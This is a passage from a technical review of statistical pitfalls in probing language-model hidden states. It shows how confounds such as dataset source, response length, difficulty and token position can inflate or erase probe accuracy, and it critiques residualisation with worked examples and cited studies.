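Kirin's puzzles also differ in difficulty, which predicts errors without any access to the model. Kirin tested this on 1,164 new puzzles. Token confidence, the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, reached an AUROC of 0.530 as a baseline, compared with 0.683 for the hidden states. Kirin then added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof, which raised it to 0.681. Adding the hidden states to this larger baseline raised the AUROC to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

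A technical fault hid this in Kirin's earlier analyses. The combined classifier first compressed all its inputs with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. With 24,576 hidden-state values and only a handful of surface features, the surface features kept 0.011% of the weight in one dataset. The combined classifier was in effect the hidden-state probe alone, so comparing the two could not reveal any overlap. Kirin now compresses only the hidden states and adds the surface features afterwards.

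Comparing a correct and an incorrect response to the same puzzle controls for difficulty and every other property of the question. In 73 such pairs, the probe scored the correct response higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token confidence and the puzzle features. This is good evidence that the probe detects more than difficulty. However, a TF-IDF classifier got 75% of the same pairs right, so the result doesn't show that the probe detects anything hidden from a reader of the text. Across all 237 available pairs, TF-IDF got 76% right and the probe 71%.

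Kirin found a likely cue in the timing of the answers. The incorrect response reached its final answer first in 185 of the 237 pairs. The probe was right 76% of the time in those pairs and 52% of the time in the other 52. Both the probe and the word counts may be detecting early signs that the model is about to answer too soon. The same comparison gave no clear result on GSM8K or on a second version of the model.

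Studies of reasoning modes can't use this method directly, because a prompt has the same assigned mode every time the model answers it.

### Labels that depend on the model

Whether a model will answer correctly or refuse depends on the model as well as the question. A text classifier can learn how the model affects the label only from labelled examples, while a probe also uses the model's hidden states. A probe that beats a text baseline on such a label is therefore more interesting than one that beats it on a label fixed by the dataset.

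Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured this advantage on 784 factual questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and gave a wrong answer, or confabulation, to 402. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Kazei compared it with four baselines. One was TF-IDF, and another used simple features of the question such as its length, the year it mentions and its number of capitalised words. The last two added the subject area and then a human estimate of how hard the question would be. The measure of interest was

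$$h_{\text{adds}} = \text{accuracy of the probe at its best layer} - \text{accuracy of the strongest baseline}$$

| What the classifiers predict | Always the more common label | Strongest baseline | Probe | $h_{\text{adds}}$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, facts from before the training cut-off | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
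| Correct or not, obscure facts from before the cut-off | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |

In the second row, the probe would appear to beat its baseline by 32 points if a study reported only the first and third columns of figures. Features of the question account for all but three of those points. The remaining three are doubtful because Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines, which slightly favours the probe, and because accuracy varied by about four points between folds.

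The probe's advantage over TF-IDF on refusals is larger than the variation between folds, but it depends on the labels. The original labels came from Qwen3-1.7B grading its own answers. When Kazei used labels from a stricter grader with web search, the probe's lead on refusals fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, while its lead on correctness rose from 6.0 to 9.8. Nearly all the refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction in the last layer corresponds to the word "as". The hidden state predicts refusals better than the question does, partly because it already determines the first word of the reply.

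The small advantage for correctness does not hold for every model. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, hidden states added 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong, since a larger Qwen model showed no comparable gain on PopQA. The ranking changes for refusals on the original questions, where hidden states added 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and only 2.2 for Llama. A baseline comparison on one model is therefore little evidence of how a probe would compare on another.

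### High and low baselines

With TF-IDF at 96%, no probe can lead by more than four points, even if the model represents reasoning perfectly. But a high baseline does not prove that the probe relies on the same cues, because two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons. The informative prompts are those the baseline gets wrong. Nabi's probe got at least 15 of those 16 right, so it did more than reproduce the word weights. This result does not show whether the probe recognised reasoning or the style of a mathematics dataset, because either cue gives the right label for all 16.

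A low baseline score means that one feature, in the form the classifier received it, can't fully explain the probe's accuracy. Length alone, at 64.75%, can't account for a probe at 99.75%. But several weak features can account for it together. In the three pooled benchmarks, option count identifies the αNLI prompts, and guessing between the other two gives 66.7% accuracy overall. If only LogiQA prompts had a long passage, a passage rule would identify those, and guessing between ARC and αNLI would also give 66.7%. A classifier given both features would make no errors. Tested separately, neither feature would seem to explain a perfect probe, so the baseline should include all the measured confounds at once.

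## Removing the confound by regression, and why the result can be guaranteed in advance

Residualisation tries to remove the confounds from the hidden states. The researcher predicts each hidden state from the confounds by regression, subtracts the prediction and trains a new probe on what is left. When Sahoo and colleagues did this, the probe's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%. They call this their key result and conclude that format explains all of the separation between the three reasoning modes. But in their data the source determines the category, so the procedure would push a linear probe to chance whatever the hidden states contained.

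### From confounds to residuals

The procedure starts with a confound vector for each prompt. Sahoo and colleagues used five numbers:

$$\mathbf{f}_i = (s_i^{\text{LogiQA}},\; s_i^{\text{ARC}},\; s_i^{\alpha\text{NLI}},\; n_i,\; \ell_i)$$

The first three entries are a one-hot code for the source, with 1 for the prompt's own benchmark and 0 for the other two. The fourth is the option count $n_i$, and the fifth is the response length $\ell_i$. An ARC prompt with four options and a 180-token answer has the vector (0, 1, 0, 4, 180).

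Ridge regression then predicts each of the 5,120 entries of the hidden state from these five numbers. For entry $j$, it chooses an offset $a_j$ and five weights $\mathbf{b}_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(h_{ij} - a_j - \mathbf{b}_j\cdot\mathbf{f}_i\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{b}_j\rVert^2$$

The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights, and setting it to zero gives ordinary least squares. Together, the 5,120 predictions form a predicted hidden state $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i$. The residual is $\mathbf{r}_i = \mathbf{h}_i - \hat{\mathbf{h}}_i$, and the new probe learns to predict the original labels from the residuals.

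The new probe's accuracy of 33.5% is better than chance by about one prompt in 750. A probe for the source also fell to 33.5%, which the regression guaranteed.

Option count adds no information to the vector, because the source already determines it. Of the five numbers, only response length can differ between two prompts from the same benchmark.

### Subtracting the source subtracts the category

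If the regression uses only the source and has no penalty, its prediction for every LogiQA prompt is the average of all the LogiQA hidden states. Each residual is a prompt's deviation from its own benchmark's average, so the residuals average zero within every benchmark. Since each reasoning mode has its own benchmark, they also average zero within every mode. Adding response length to the regression does not change this, because least-squares residuals sum to zero over any group that has its own 0/1 predictor.

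The confound variable in effect encodes the label, so regressing it out removes every average difference between the labels. The probe is then trained to predict the label from the residuals.

With a penalty, a little of the difference survives. If source is the only predictor and each source has $n$ prompts, the average residual of source $s$ is

$$\bar{\mathbf{r}}_s = \frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}\,(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_s - \bar{\mathbf{h}})$$

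where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_s$ is the source's average hidden state and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the overall average. With 250 prompts per source and an illustrative penalty of 1, the fraction is 1/251, or 0.4%. Two benchmarks whose averages were 100 units apart end up 0.4 units apart, while the prompts within each benchmark are as spread out as before. A probe could use this on new prompts only if, in some direction, the spread were about as small as the remaining gap.

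A penalty of 250 would leave half of the difference, and a previously perfect probe might stay close to perfect. The accuracy on residuals therefore depends on the regression penalty, which the paper does not state, and not on whether the original difference came from format or from reasoning.

### The equal-means theorem

The step from equal averages to a chance-level probe has a proof, in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on deliberately deleting a concept, such as gender, from a model's activations. Let $X$ be the hidden state and $Z$ the label. A linear predictor computes one score per category, $\eta(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}$, and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the scores fit the true label. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{L}$ is convex in the scores and that every category has the same average hidden state, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] = \mathbb{E}[X]$.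 No linear predictor can then have a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which ignores the hidden state altogether:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{W}X,\,Z)\big] \;\ge\; \inf_{\mathbf{c}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{c},\,Z)\big] \quad\text{for all } \mathbf{W}, \mathbf{b}$$

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a convex loss over a category is at least the loss at the category's average score. For a linear predictor, this average score is $\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{W}\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i]$. If the average of $X$ is the same in every category, the average score is too, so the lower bound is the loss of a constant predictor.

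The theorem applies to the usual probe, logistic regression, because it minimises a convex loss. With three categories of equal size, the best constant predictor gives each a probability of one third, for a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. Sahoo and colleagues' probe also penalises large weights. If the category averages in its training data are equal, non-zero weights add to the penalty without lowering the loss, so training sets them all to zero. The probe then gives every prompt the same label and scores 33.3%.

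This is true in any number of dimensions. A probe with 5,120 inputs can generally fit even random labels, but once the category averages are equal, it can't fit the true labels of its own training prompts.

*LEACE* also proves the converse, that if no linear predictor beats the constant one on logistic loss, the category averages must be equal. Finding that a logistic probe can do no better than a constant on the residuals is therefore the same as finding that their category averages are equal, which the regression had already ensured.

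### A planted category signal

An invented example with a known answer shows what the test can detect. Each hidden state has two entries. The format entry is 5 for prompts from source 1 and −5 for prompts from source 2. The category entry is 1 for deductive prompts and −1 for abductive ones, so this imaginary model represents the category.

If source 1 has only deductive prompts and source 2 only abductive ones, the hidden states are (5, 1) and (−5, −1), which are also the two sources' averages. Subtracting each source's average from its hidden states leaves (0, 0) for every prompt, which removes the category along with the format.

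Now suppose each source is half deductive and half abductive. The source averages are then (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Subtracting each prompt's source average removes the format and preserves the planted signal, leaving (0, 1) for every deductive prompt and (0, −1) for every abductive one.

| Deductive share in source 1 | Deductive share in source 2 | Format gap left, out of 10 | Category gap left, out of 2 |
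|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.72 |
| 75% | 25% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 2 |

If a share $p$ of source 1 and $1-p$ of source 2 is deductive, the remaining category gap is $8p(1-p)$. In the top row it is zero, and it would also be zero if the planted gap had been 200 or if the model had no category entry, so the test can't distinguish these cases. The fall to 33.5% therefore shows only that the three pooled benchmarks can't separate format from reasoning mode. The hidden states may still encode the reasoning modes, although Sahoo and colleagues write that "no reasoning-specific geometry remains after deconfounding".

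In the two middle rows, the regression removes part of the planted signal because it attributes to the source a difference that comes from the mix of categories. It also creates a difference between sources within a category. In the 75% row, the category entry of a deductive prompt becomes 0.5 in source 1 and 1.5 in source 2, so the source can now be read from it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes making groups equal overall from making them equal within each category of the task.

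One solution is to regress the hidden states on source and category together, then subtract only the source's part. This preserves the full gap of 2 in every row except the top one, where the source and category columns are identical, so the regression can't determine how much of the difference belongs to each. SPLINCE, a more selective erasure method analysed in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, fails in that case for the same reason. It removes linear information about a confound while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the task label, but under perfect confounding, the covariance it should remove is the same as the one it should preserve.

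Matching would have exposed the problem immediately, whereas regression returns an accuracy even when the modes can't be balanced. A researcher who tried to balance the three modes within each benchmark would find no abductive prompts in LogiQA and no deductive ones in αNLI, and would end up with an empty dataset.

### The regression left for future work

Sahoo and colleagues concede that their method may remove genuine signal along with the format, because source "can explain nearly all variance" in the hidden states. They call the analysis conservative. That description is fair for a claim that the model represents reasoning modes, which would have to pass a very demanding test. But they use the result to claim the opposite, that format explains everything, and removing too much signal makes that conclusion easier to reach.

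The probe would fall to chance even if source explained only 5% of the variance. Three averages lie in a plane, so the differences between them span at most two of the 5,120 dimensions. The erasure method in *LEACE* removes no more than those two dimensions (after rescaling the data) and still guarantees that no linear predictor can beat a constant.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest a milder alternative that regresses out only option count and response length. They did not try it, but we can roughly predict the outcome from the design and their other results.

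Regressing out option count alone would centre the αNLI prompts on zero, and the LogiQA and ARC prompts on zero as one combined group. The distance between LogiQA and ARC would not change, so their clusters would sit on opposite sides of the αNLI cluster, each half that distance from it. A three-way linear probe can still separate three clusters in a row by choosing the middle category when neither outer one scores high. The earlier test on the four-option subset showed that a probe separates LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly. The three-way probe's accuracy should therefore be at least about two thirds, even if it mislabels every αNLI prompt, and it could be close to 100%.

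How much response length would remove depends on how far the benchmarks differ in length. Suppose that answers average 300 tokens for LogiQA and 200 for ARC, with a standard deviation of 50 within every benchmark, and that length has no effect on the hidden state within a benchmark. After accounting for option count, the difference between LogiQA and ARC makes up 40% of the variation in length:

$$\frac{500\times 50^2}{500\times 50^2 + 750\times 50^2} = 0.4$$

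The regression would then attribute 40% of the distance between the two clouds to length. The remaining 60% would probably be enough to keep a probe well above chance.

Unlike the regression on source, the regression on option count and response length could have come out either way. High accuracy would refute the claim that these two variables explain the separation, but it would not support separate reasoning modes, because LogiQA and ARC would still differ in other ways. A fall to chance would be harder to interpret, partly because the model produces the response, so the length may result from the processing the study is looking for.

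### When the confound only partly matches the label

Regression is a useful control when the label varies among prompts with the same value of the confound. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe on the prompt's hidden state to predict whether the code the model was about to write would be correct. Regressing prompt length out of every entry of the hidden state lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.842, while a classifier given prompt length alone reached 0.657. The probes trained by Subhnil and colleagues lost more under a similar correction but also stayed well above chance. These designs did not fix the outcome in advance, so the remaining performance is evidence that the probes use something beyond a linear effect of the measured confounds.

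*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate sources, includes a probe for specious methodology in OLMo 3.1 32B. The probe's average AUROC across subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79 after a correction for length. Length alone reached an AUROC of 0.81 within subject areas when the study pooled its predictions, but the figure ranged from 0.49 to 0.94 in individual areas because the templates differed in length.

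To correct for length, the study fitted a regression that predicted length from the hidden state, then removed the direction the regression had used. This may not remove length. For example, if the first entry of a hidden state is length plus an unrelated disturbance, $\ell + d$, and the second is the disturbance alone, $d$, the best prediction of length is the first entry minus the second. Removing that direction leaves only the sum of the two entries, $\ell + 2d$, which still rises with length. Predicting each entry from length and subtracting the prediction would instead have left $d$ in both entries and no trace of length. *LEACE* shows that, in general, the transformed hidden states must have zero covariance with whatever the researcher wants to remove. Some of the remaining 0.79 could therefore still come from length.

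### Fitting the regression on the training folds

The equal-means theorem applies to the data on which the probe trains. A regression on source fitted to the whole dataset makes the category averages equal across all 750 prompts, but not within the training folds of a cross-validation. Each fold holds out 50 of the 250 deductive prompts. Since the residuals of all 250 sum to zero, the average of the 200 training prompts must be minus one quarter of the average of the 50 held-out prompts:

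$$200\,\bar{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{train}} + 50\,\bar{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{test}} = \mathbf{0} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{train}} = -\tfrac{1}{4}\,\bar{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{test}}$$

On average, the deductive training prompts are shifted in the opposite direction from the held-out deductive prompts. The probe learns this reversed pattern and can score below chance.

For example, suppose three deductive prompts have residuals of 3, −1 and −2, and the abductive residuals also average zero. A simple classifier assigns each held-out prompt to the category with the nearer average. If we hold out the 3, the other two deductive prompts average −1.5, so 3 is nearer to the abductive average of 0 and gets the wrong label. Holding out −1 leaves a deductive average of 0.5, and holding out −2 leaves an average of 1, so those prompts also get the wrong label. The classifier scores 0%, like the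 one in Görgen and colleagues' counterbalanced example, and for a similar reason.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) measured this effect on random data with no signal in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. They varied the number of features from 1 to 1,000 and the correlation between the confound and the label from 0 to 1. When they fitted the regression to the whole dataset, accuracy dropped further below 50% as either increased. With 1,000 features and a perfectly correlated confound, accuracy was 0%.

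The bias is easy to miss in a check with few features. In another of their simulations, with 200 samples, five features and a correlation of 0.65, regression on the whole dataset worked as intended. The reversal shifts each feature's average only slightly, but a classifier adds up these shifts across all its features, so the bias is a serious risk in a probing study with 5,120 dimensions.

The solution is to estimate the regression on the training folds only and apply the same coefficients to the held-out fold. If $\mathbf{C}$ holds the confounds (with a column of ones for the offset) and $\mathbf{H}$ the hidden states, one row per prompt, then

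$$\hat{\mathbf{B}} = (\mathbf{C}_{\text{train}}^{\top}\mathbf{C}_{\text{train}})^{-1}\mathbf{C}_{\text{train}}^{\top}\mathbf{H}_{\text{train}}$$

$$\mathbf{R}_{\text{train}} = \mathbf{H}_{\text{train}} - \mathbf{C}_{\text{train}}\hat{\mathbf{B}}, \qquad \mathbf{R}_{\text{test}} = \mathbf{H}_{\text{test}} - \mathbf{C}_{\text{test}}\hat{\mathbf{B}}$$

In the simulations on random data, this fold-wise version stayed at chance for every number of features and every strength of confound. *Family lexicon*, a study that uses language models to analyse brain recordings, later applied it to name length, because the names were of people and places its participants knew personally and could not be matched for length in advance.

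Snoek and colleagues also tried both versions on brain scans of 217 people, predicting gender while controlling for brain size. Brain size alone predicted gender with an F1 score of about 0.8, where chance was 0.5. Fitting the regression to everyone at once made performance fall below chance in all analyses of one type of scan and some analyses of the other. Fold-wise regression lowered performance but left it above chance in every analysis.

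Snoek and colleagues suggest that the bias may explain why two earlier studies disagreed. Todd and colleagues (2013) regressed reaction time out of brain recordings, fitting the regression to the whole dataset, and could no longer decode from many brain areas which rule a participant was following. Woolgar and colleagues (2014) controlled for reaction time in another way and could still decode the rules from many areas.

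Sahoo and colleagues do not state which version they used. A score of 33.5% is what fold-wise regression should give under perfect confounding. Fitting the regression to all the data could well have pushed the score below chance, although the small difference that ridge regression leaves behind would raise it. Neither version can show whether the probe reads format or reasoning mode. In the simulations, the fold-wise method correctly scored at chance on data without a signal, but with a perfectly correlated confound it would also score at chance on data with one.

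As an alternative, Snoek and colleagues tested post hoc counterbalancing, which means discarding samples until the confound no longer correlates significantly with the label. They discarded 46% of the participants for one type of scan and 40% for the other, yet the classifier often did better than before. A simulation suggested that discarding samples had made the task easier. From 1,000 random datasets, they chose the one where counterbalancing raised accuracy the most, from 58.9% to 80.1%. In that dataset, the classifier mislabelled 75% of the samples that counterbalancing had discarded, compared with 20% of those it had kept.

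In their 2018 preprint, they extend this criticism to all balancing, including balancing before data collection. In the 2019 journal version, they limit it to post hoc counterbalancing and conclude only that fold-wise regression "appears to" control for confounds appropriately. The narrower claim seems right, because a researcher who writes every category in every format from the start doesn't need to discard difficult items. But the finding is a reason for caution about the length-matched prompts in Nabi's study, which are a tiny fraction of the original collection.

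### What linear removal leaves behind

Regressing hidden states on length removes only the part that varies linearly with length. Suppose prompts are 100, 200 or 300 tokens long, in equal numbers, and one entry of the hidden state is 0 for the medium prompts and 1 for the short and long ones. The best straight line through these values is flat, so the regression subtracts the same constant from every value and leaves the pattern unchanged. If all the medium prompts are deductive and the rest are abductive, a linear probe on the residuals can still score 100% by reading length.

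Snoek and colleagues mention non-linear effects as a limitation when the classifier is non-linear, and suggest removing the confound with a non-linear regression. The example shows that a linear probe can have the same problem, because the language model may already have computed a non-linear function of length. One-hot predictors for bins of length would solve it here, because the regression could then fit a separate average for each bin.

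A complementary check is to train a flexible classifier on the confound alone. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* trained a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a small neural network on prompt length, and none scored higher than logistic regression's 0.657. Non-linear effects of length are therefore unlikely to explain the 0.842 that remained after the linear removal, though other properties of the prompt still could.

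One-hot source codes leave no non-linear relationship for the regression to miss, but removing them equalises only the sources' average hidden states. Each source's cloud of hidden states keeps its shape, including any differences in intrinsic dimension, and a non-linear probe might use these differences to identify the benchmark from the residuals. If it can, the residuals still contain format information, even though the linear probe is at chance.

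Some linear rules can also beat chance when the averages are equal, because the theorem limits a probe's loss, not its accuracy. For example, if four deductive residuals are 1, 1, 1 and −3 and four abductive residuals are all 0, both categories average zero and logistic regression learns a weight of zero. But a rule that labels residuals above 0.5 as deductive gets seven of the eight right, and ranking the prompts by their residuals gives an AUROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC. In brain imaging, *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* warns that a linear classifier can distinguish two conditions by their patterns of noise alone. As a control analysis, that study deliberately subtracted each condition's training average to see what a classifier could do with the remaining differences.

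Stronger erasure methods are designed to make the hidden states fully independent of the confound, which would remove differences in the shape of their distribution as well as in its mean. When each reasoning mode has its own dataset, this would also make the hidden states fully independent of the mode.

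## Response length: a confound or a consequence of the computation

A prompt's layout, option count and source dataset are set before the model reads it, but the response is generated afterwards. When a probe reads the last prompt token, the length of the response can't have influenced the hidden state. If the two are related, either the hidden state helps determine the length or something in the prompt affects both. In their regression, Sahoo and colleagues treated response length as another nuisance variable to remove, but whether it is one depends on why the answers in one category are longer.

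### Two reasons for a difference in length

Suppose a model writes longer answers to deductive prompts than to abductive ones. One possible reason is that the deductive prompts come from a benchmark with long passages and four options, which take more words to discuss. A probe could then label prompts correctly by picking up the likely length of the answer, without detecting anything about deduction. In that case, adjusting for length would remove a misleading cue.

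Response length may also differ because of the reasoning itself. Deduction may require several written steps, while an abductive answer only has to compare two stories. If so, length is a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect, and adjusting for it would remove some of the effect the study is meant to detect.

A regression can't determine whether response length is a confound or a consequence of the computation. Suppose that one entry of the hidden state is 1 for deductive prompts and −1 for abductive ones, and that deductive answers average 250 tokens and abductive answers 150, with a standard deviation of 50 in each category. Regressing the entry on length gives a slope of 0.01 per token, so subtracting the prediction shrinks the gap between the categories from 2 to 1. The entry might represent deduction, which makes answers longer, or a four-option layout, which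 also makes them longer. The data are identical in both cases, so the regression may have removed a confound or half of a real finding.

A probe is easier to interpret if its accuracy stays high after correcting for length than if it drops. When it stays high, a linear effect of length can't be the whole explanation, whatever made the answers longer.

### How the last prompt token can predict length

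A question often determines roughly how long its answer will be. A proof, for example, takes many more words than the name of Peru's capital. The hidden state at the last prompt token can carry information about that length, and the model can use it at every later position.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. They trained small neural networks to predict the number of tokens in the response from hidden states at the end of the prompt. The prompts came from UltraChat and AlpacaEval, two collections of open-ended requests. For the instruction-tuned models, the predictions clustered around the actual lengths and correlated strongly with them. The correlations for the base models were weaker but still positive. Networks trained on one collection were less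 accurate on the other, although the correlation stayed strongly positive. Dong and colleagues could also predict how many steps a model would write when solving a mathematics problem, which is closer to the potential confound in studies of reasoning modes.

Their networks had a hidden layer, so the results don't show how much of this information a linear probe could use. Performance levelled off at around 16 hidden units, which suggests that the relationship is fairly simple.

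Dong and colleagues interpret the predictions as evidence that models plan their responses, but a hidden state that encodes only the type of question would also predict length. They argue against simple correlation by pointing out that the predictions are poor in early layers and best in the middle ones. This pattern would appear even without planning, because chat prompts normally end in the same template tokens, so the hidden state there has to pick up information about the question layer by layer. Either a plan or a question type in the hidden state would let a probe exploit length, so the distinction doesn't matter for a probing study.

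The size of a drop after length correction also depends partly on how precisely the researcher measured length. Dong and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so each prompt had one response. If a model samples its tokens instead, the same prompt, with the same hidden state, can produce answers of very different lengths. Dong and colleagues suggest averaging the length over several samples, such as ten. In the invented example above, suppose that all the variation within a category comes from sampling. Averaging ten responses per prompt would reduce the standard deviation from 50 to about 16 tokens, and the regression would remove 91% of the gap instead of 50%, even though the hidden states would be exactly the same.

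### Length, difficulty and correctness

Response length can also differ between categories because one contains harder questions or because the model makes more mistakes on it. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, measured how length relates to difficulty and to mistakes in two early reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled ten responses to each question from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of harder competition problems.

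| Model | Questions | Average tokens, correct responses | Average tokens, incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| R1-Distill | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |
| R1-Preview | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| R1-Preview | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |

Incorrect responses were longer in all four cases. The token limit of about 8,000 probably explains part of the difference on MATH, because a response that hits the limit before giving an answer is both long and wrong.

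Harder questions mostly account for the rest, but length and correctness are related even within a question. When Su and colleagues ranked the ten responses to each question by length, accuracy was highest for the shortest, second-shortest or fourth-shortest response, depending on the model and dataset. This variation can affect a probe that reads hidden states during the response, but not one at the last prompt token, because all ten responses start from the same hidden state.

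The relationship between response length and difficulty can change direction between datasets. On GSM8K, R1-Preview averaged 3,827 tokens on questions that it always got wrong but the other model sometimes got right. It averaged only 2,752 on questions that both models always got wrong, which were presumably harder. Su and colleagues call this underthinking. On MATH the order was reversed, with 5,240 tokens on the first group and 5,846 on the second. Length is therefore an unreliable proxy for difficulty, and correcting for one may leave much of the other uncorrected.

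In later work, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) examined whether longer responses differ in content or just contain more of everything. They used GPT-4o to label behaviours such as self-correction in 15,282 responses from 15 models. Models trained to reason at length corrected themselves more often than comparison models, but their longer responses also gave them more opportunity to do so. To account for this, the researchers sorted the responses into five bins by word count and compared the models within each bin. For text-only models, the difference in self-correction persisted in four bins and disappeared or became unclear only in the bin with the shortest responses. This test is strict because every self-correction adds words, so comparing responses of equal length removes some of the effect.

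They also trained linear probes for these behaviours on hidden states from the responses. In the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, the probe for self-correction reached an AUROC of 0.73. They kept responses to the same question in the same fold but describe no length control for the probes, so some of that score could come from detecting long responses.

### Correcting reasoning traces for length

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found a case where correcting for response length reversed the result. They recorded the hidden state at a fixed layer every ten tokens as a model wrote its reasoning, and asked whether the path of these states had a different shape on harder problems. They compared six reasoning models with matched instruction-tuned baselines on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean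 satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true). They measured each problem's difficulty by the success rates of 32 models on it.

Their main measure was directness, the straight-line distance between the first and last hidden states divided by the length of the path between them:

$$D = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_T - \mathbf{h}_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_{t-1} \rVert}$$

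A path that never turns has a directness of 1. Longer paths tend to be less direct even if nothing else about them changes. In a random walk of $T$ equal steps, the path length is proportional to $T$ but the typical distance from the start grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, so directness falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. A walk of 400 steps is about half as direct as one of 100. Since harder problems lead to longer reasoning, their paths would look less direct even if the model did the same thing for longer.

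Gjølbye and colleagues regressed directness on the logarithm of the token count, separately for each model and layer, and correlated the residuals with difficulty. On programming problems, this correction changed the median correlation for reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41, so harder problems now tended to have more direct paths.

| Problems | Reasoning models, corrected | Baselines, corrected |
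|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two groups of models differ clearly only on the programming problems. Gjølbye and colleagues found that the corrected correlation for reasoning models on these problems was +0.40 among correct responses but +0.10 among incorrect ones.

The result also depends on the form of the correction. Replacing $\log N$ with $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens, gave results that had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original ones. That correlation was about zero for a correction with logarithms on both sides, and −0.62 for a comparison of traces within length bins. The gap between reasoning models and baselines on programming problems persisted under all four methods, though its size varied. Gjølbye and colleagues consider a second measure, the variability of the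 path's curvature, more stable, but its median correlation with difficulty for reasoning models on programming problems ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four methods. A correction is clearly needed, because the raw correlation is misleading, but the corrected figure of +0.41 is much less certain.

Length also affects intrinsic dimension. Sahoo and colleagues measured this dimension across sets of prompts with a nearest-neighbour estimator. When the same estimator was applied to the hidden states within each programming trace, the median correlation between intrinsic dimension and difficulty for reasoning models was −0.41 before correcting for length and +0.03 after.

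All these corrections remove length from the shape of the path but not from the difficulty score. Gjølbye and colleagues removed length from both for their linear probes, which predict difficulty from hidden states during the response. The probes then have to predict which of two problems is harder when the model's responses to them are equally long. On programming problems, the best probes for the reasoning models explained between 22% and 37% of the remaining variance in difficulty. A regression on five properties of the prompt, such as its word count, explained about 4%.

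These probes therefore detect something about difficulty beyond a linear effect of response length. The paper gives only their corrected scores, so it does not show how much length had contributed. The scores may also understate how well the hidden states encode difficulty. If difficulty makes a model reason for longer, the correction removes the part of difficulty that length reflects.

### Position in the chain of thought

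Probes that read hidden states during the response can also use position, the number of tokens the model has already written. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced this problem in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied a hidden state from the model's step-by-step reasoning into a second run, where the prompt asked only for the answer. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. For each of 25 tasks, they trained a separate linear probe to predict this label and tested it on new questions. The average AUROC was 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen.

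Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating a state's position. Suppose a task has ten early states, eight of which recover the answer, and ten late states, two of which do. A probe that reads only position and ranks every early state above every late one would have an AUROC of 0.80.

Shuffling all 20 labels would not reveal this, because it would break the link between label and position. The control probe's score would fall to about 0.5, and the position-reading probe would appear to have a selectivity of 0.30. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead shuffle the labels only among states at the same position. The early position still has eight states labeled as recovering and the late position still has two, but the labels are assigned at random within each position. A control probe can still learn the success rate at each position and score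 0.80, so the position-reading probe has a selectivity of zero. A probe that identified every recovering state would score 1 and have a selectivity of 0.20.

| | Probe's AUROC | AUROC with labels shuffled within positions | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

Position alone therefore explains little of the probes' performance. Selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, although it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes.

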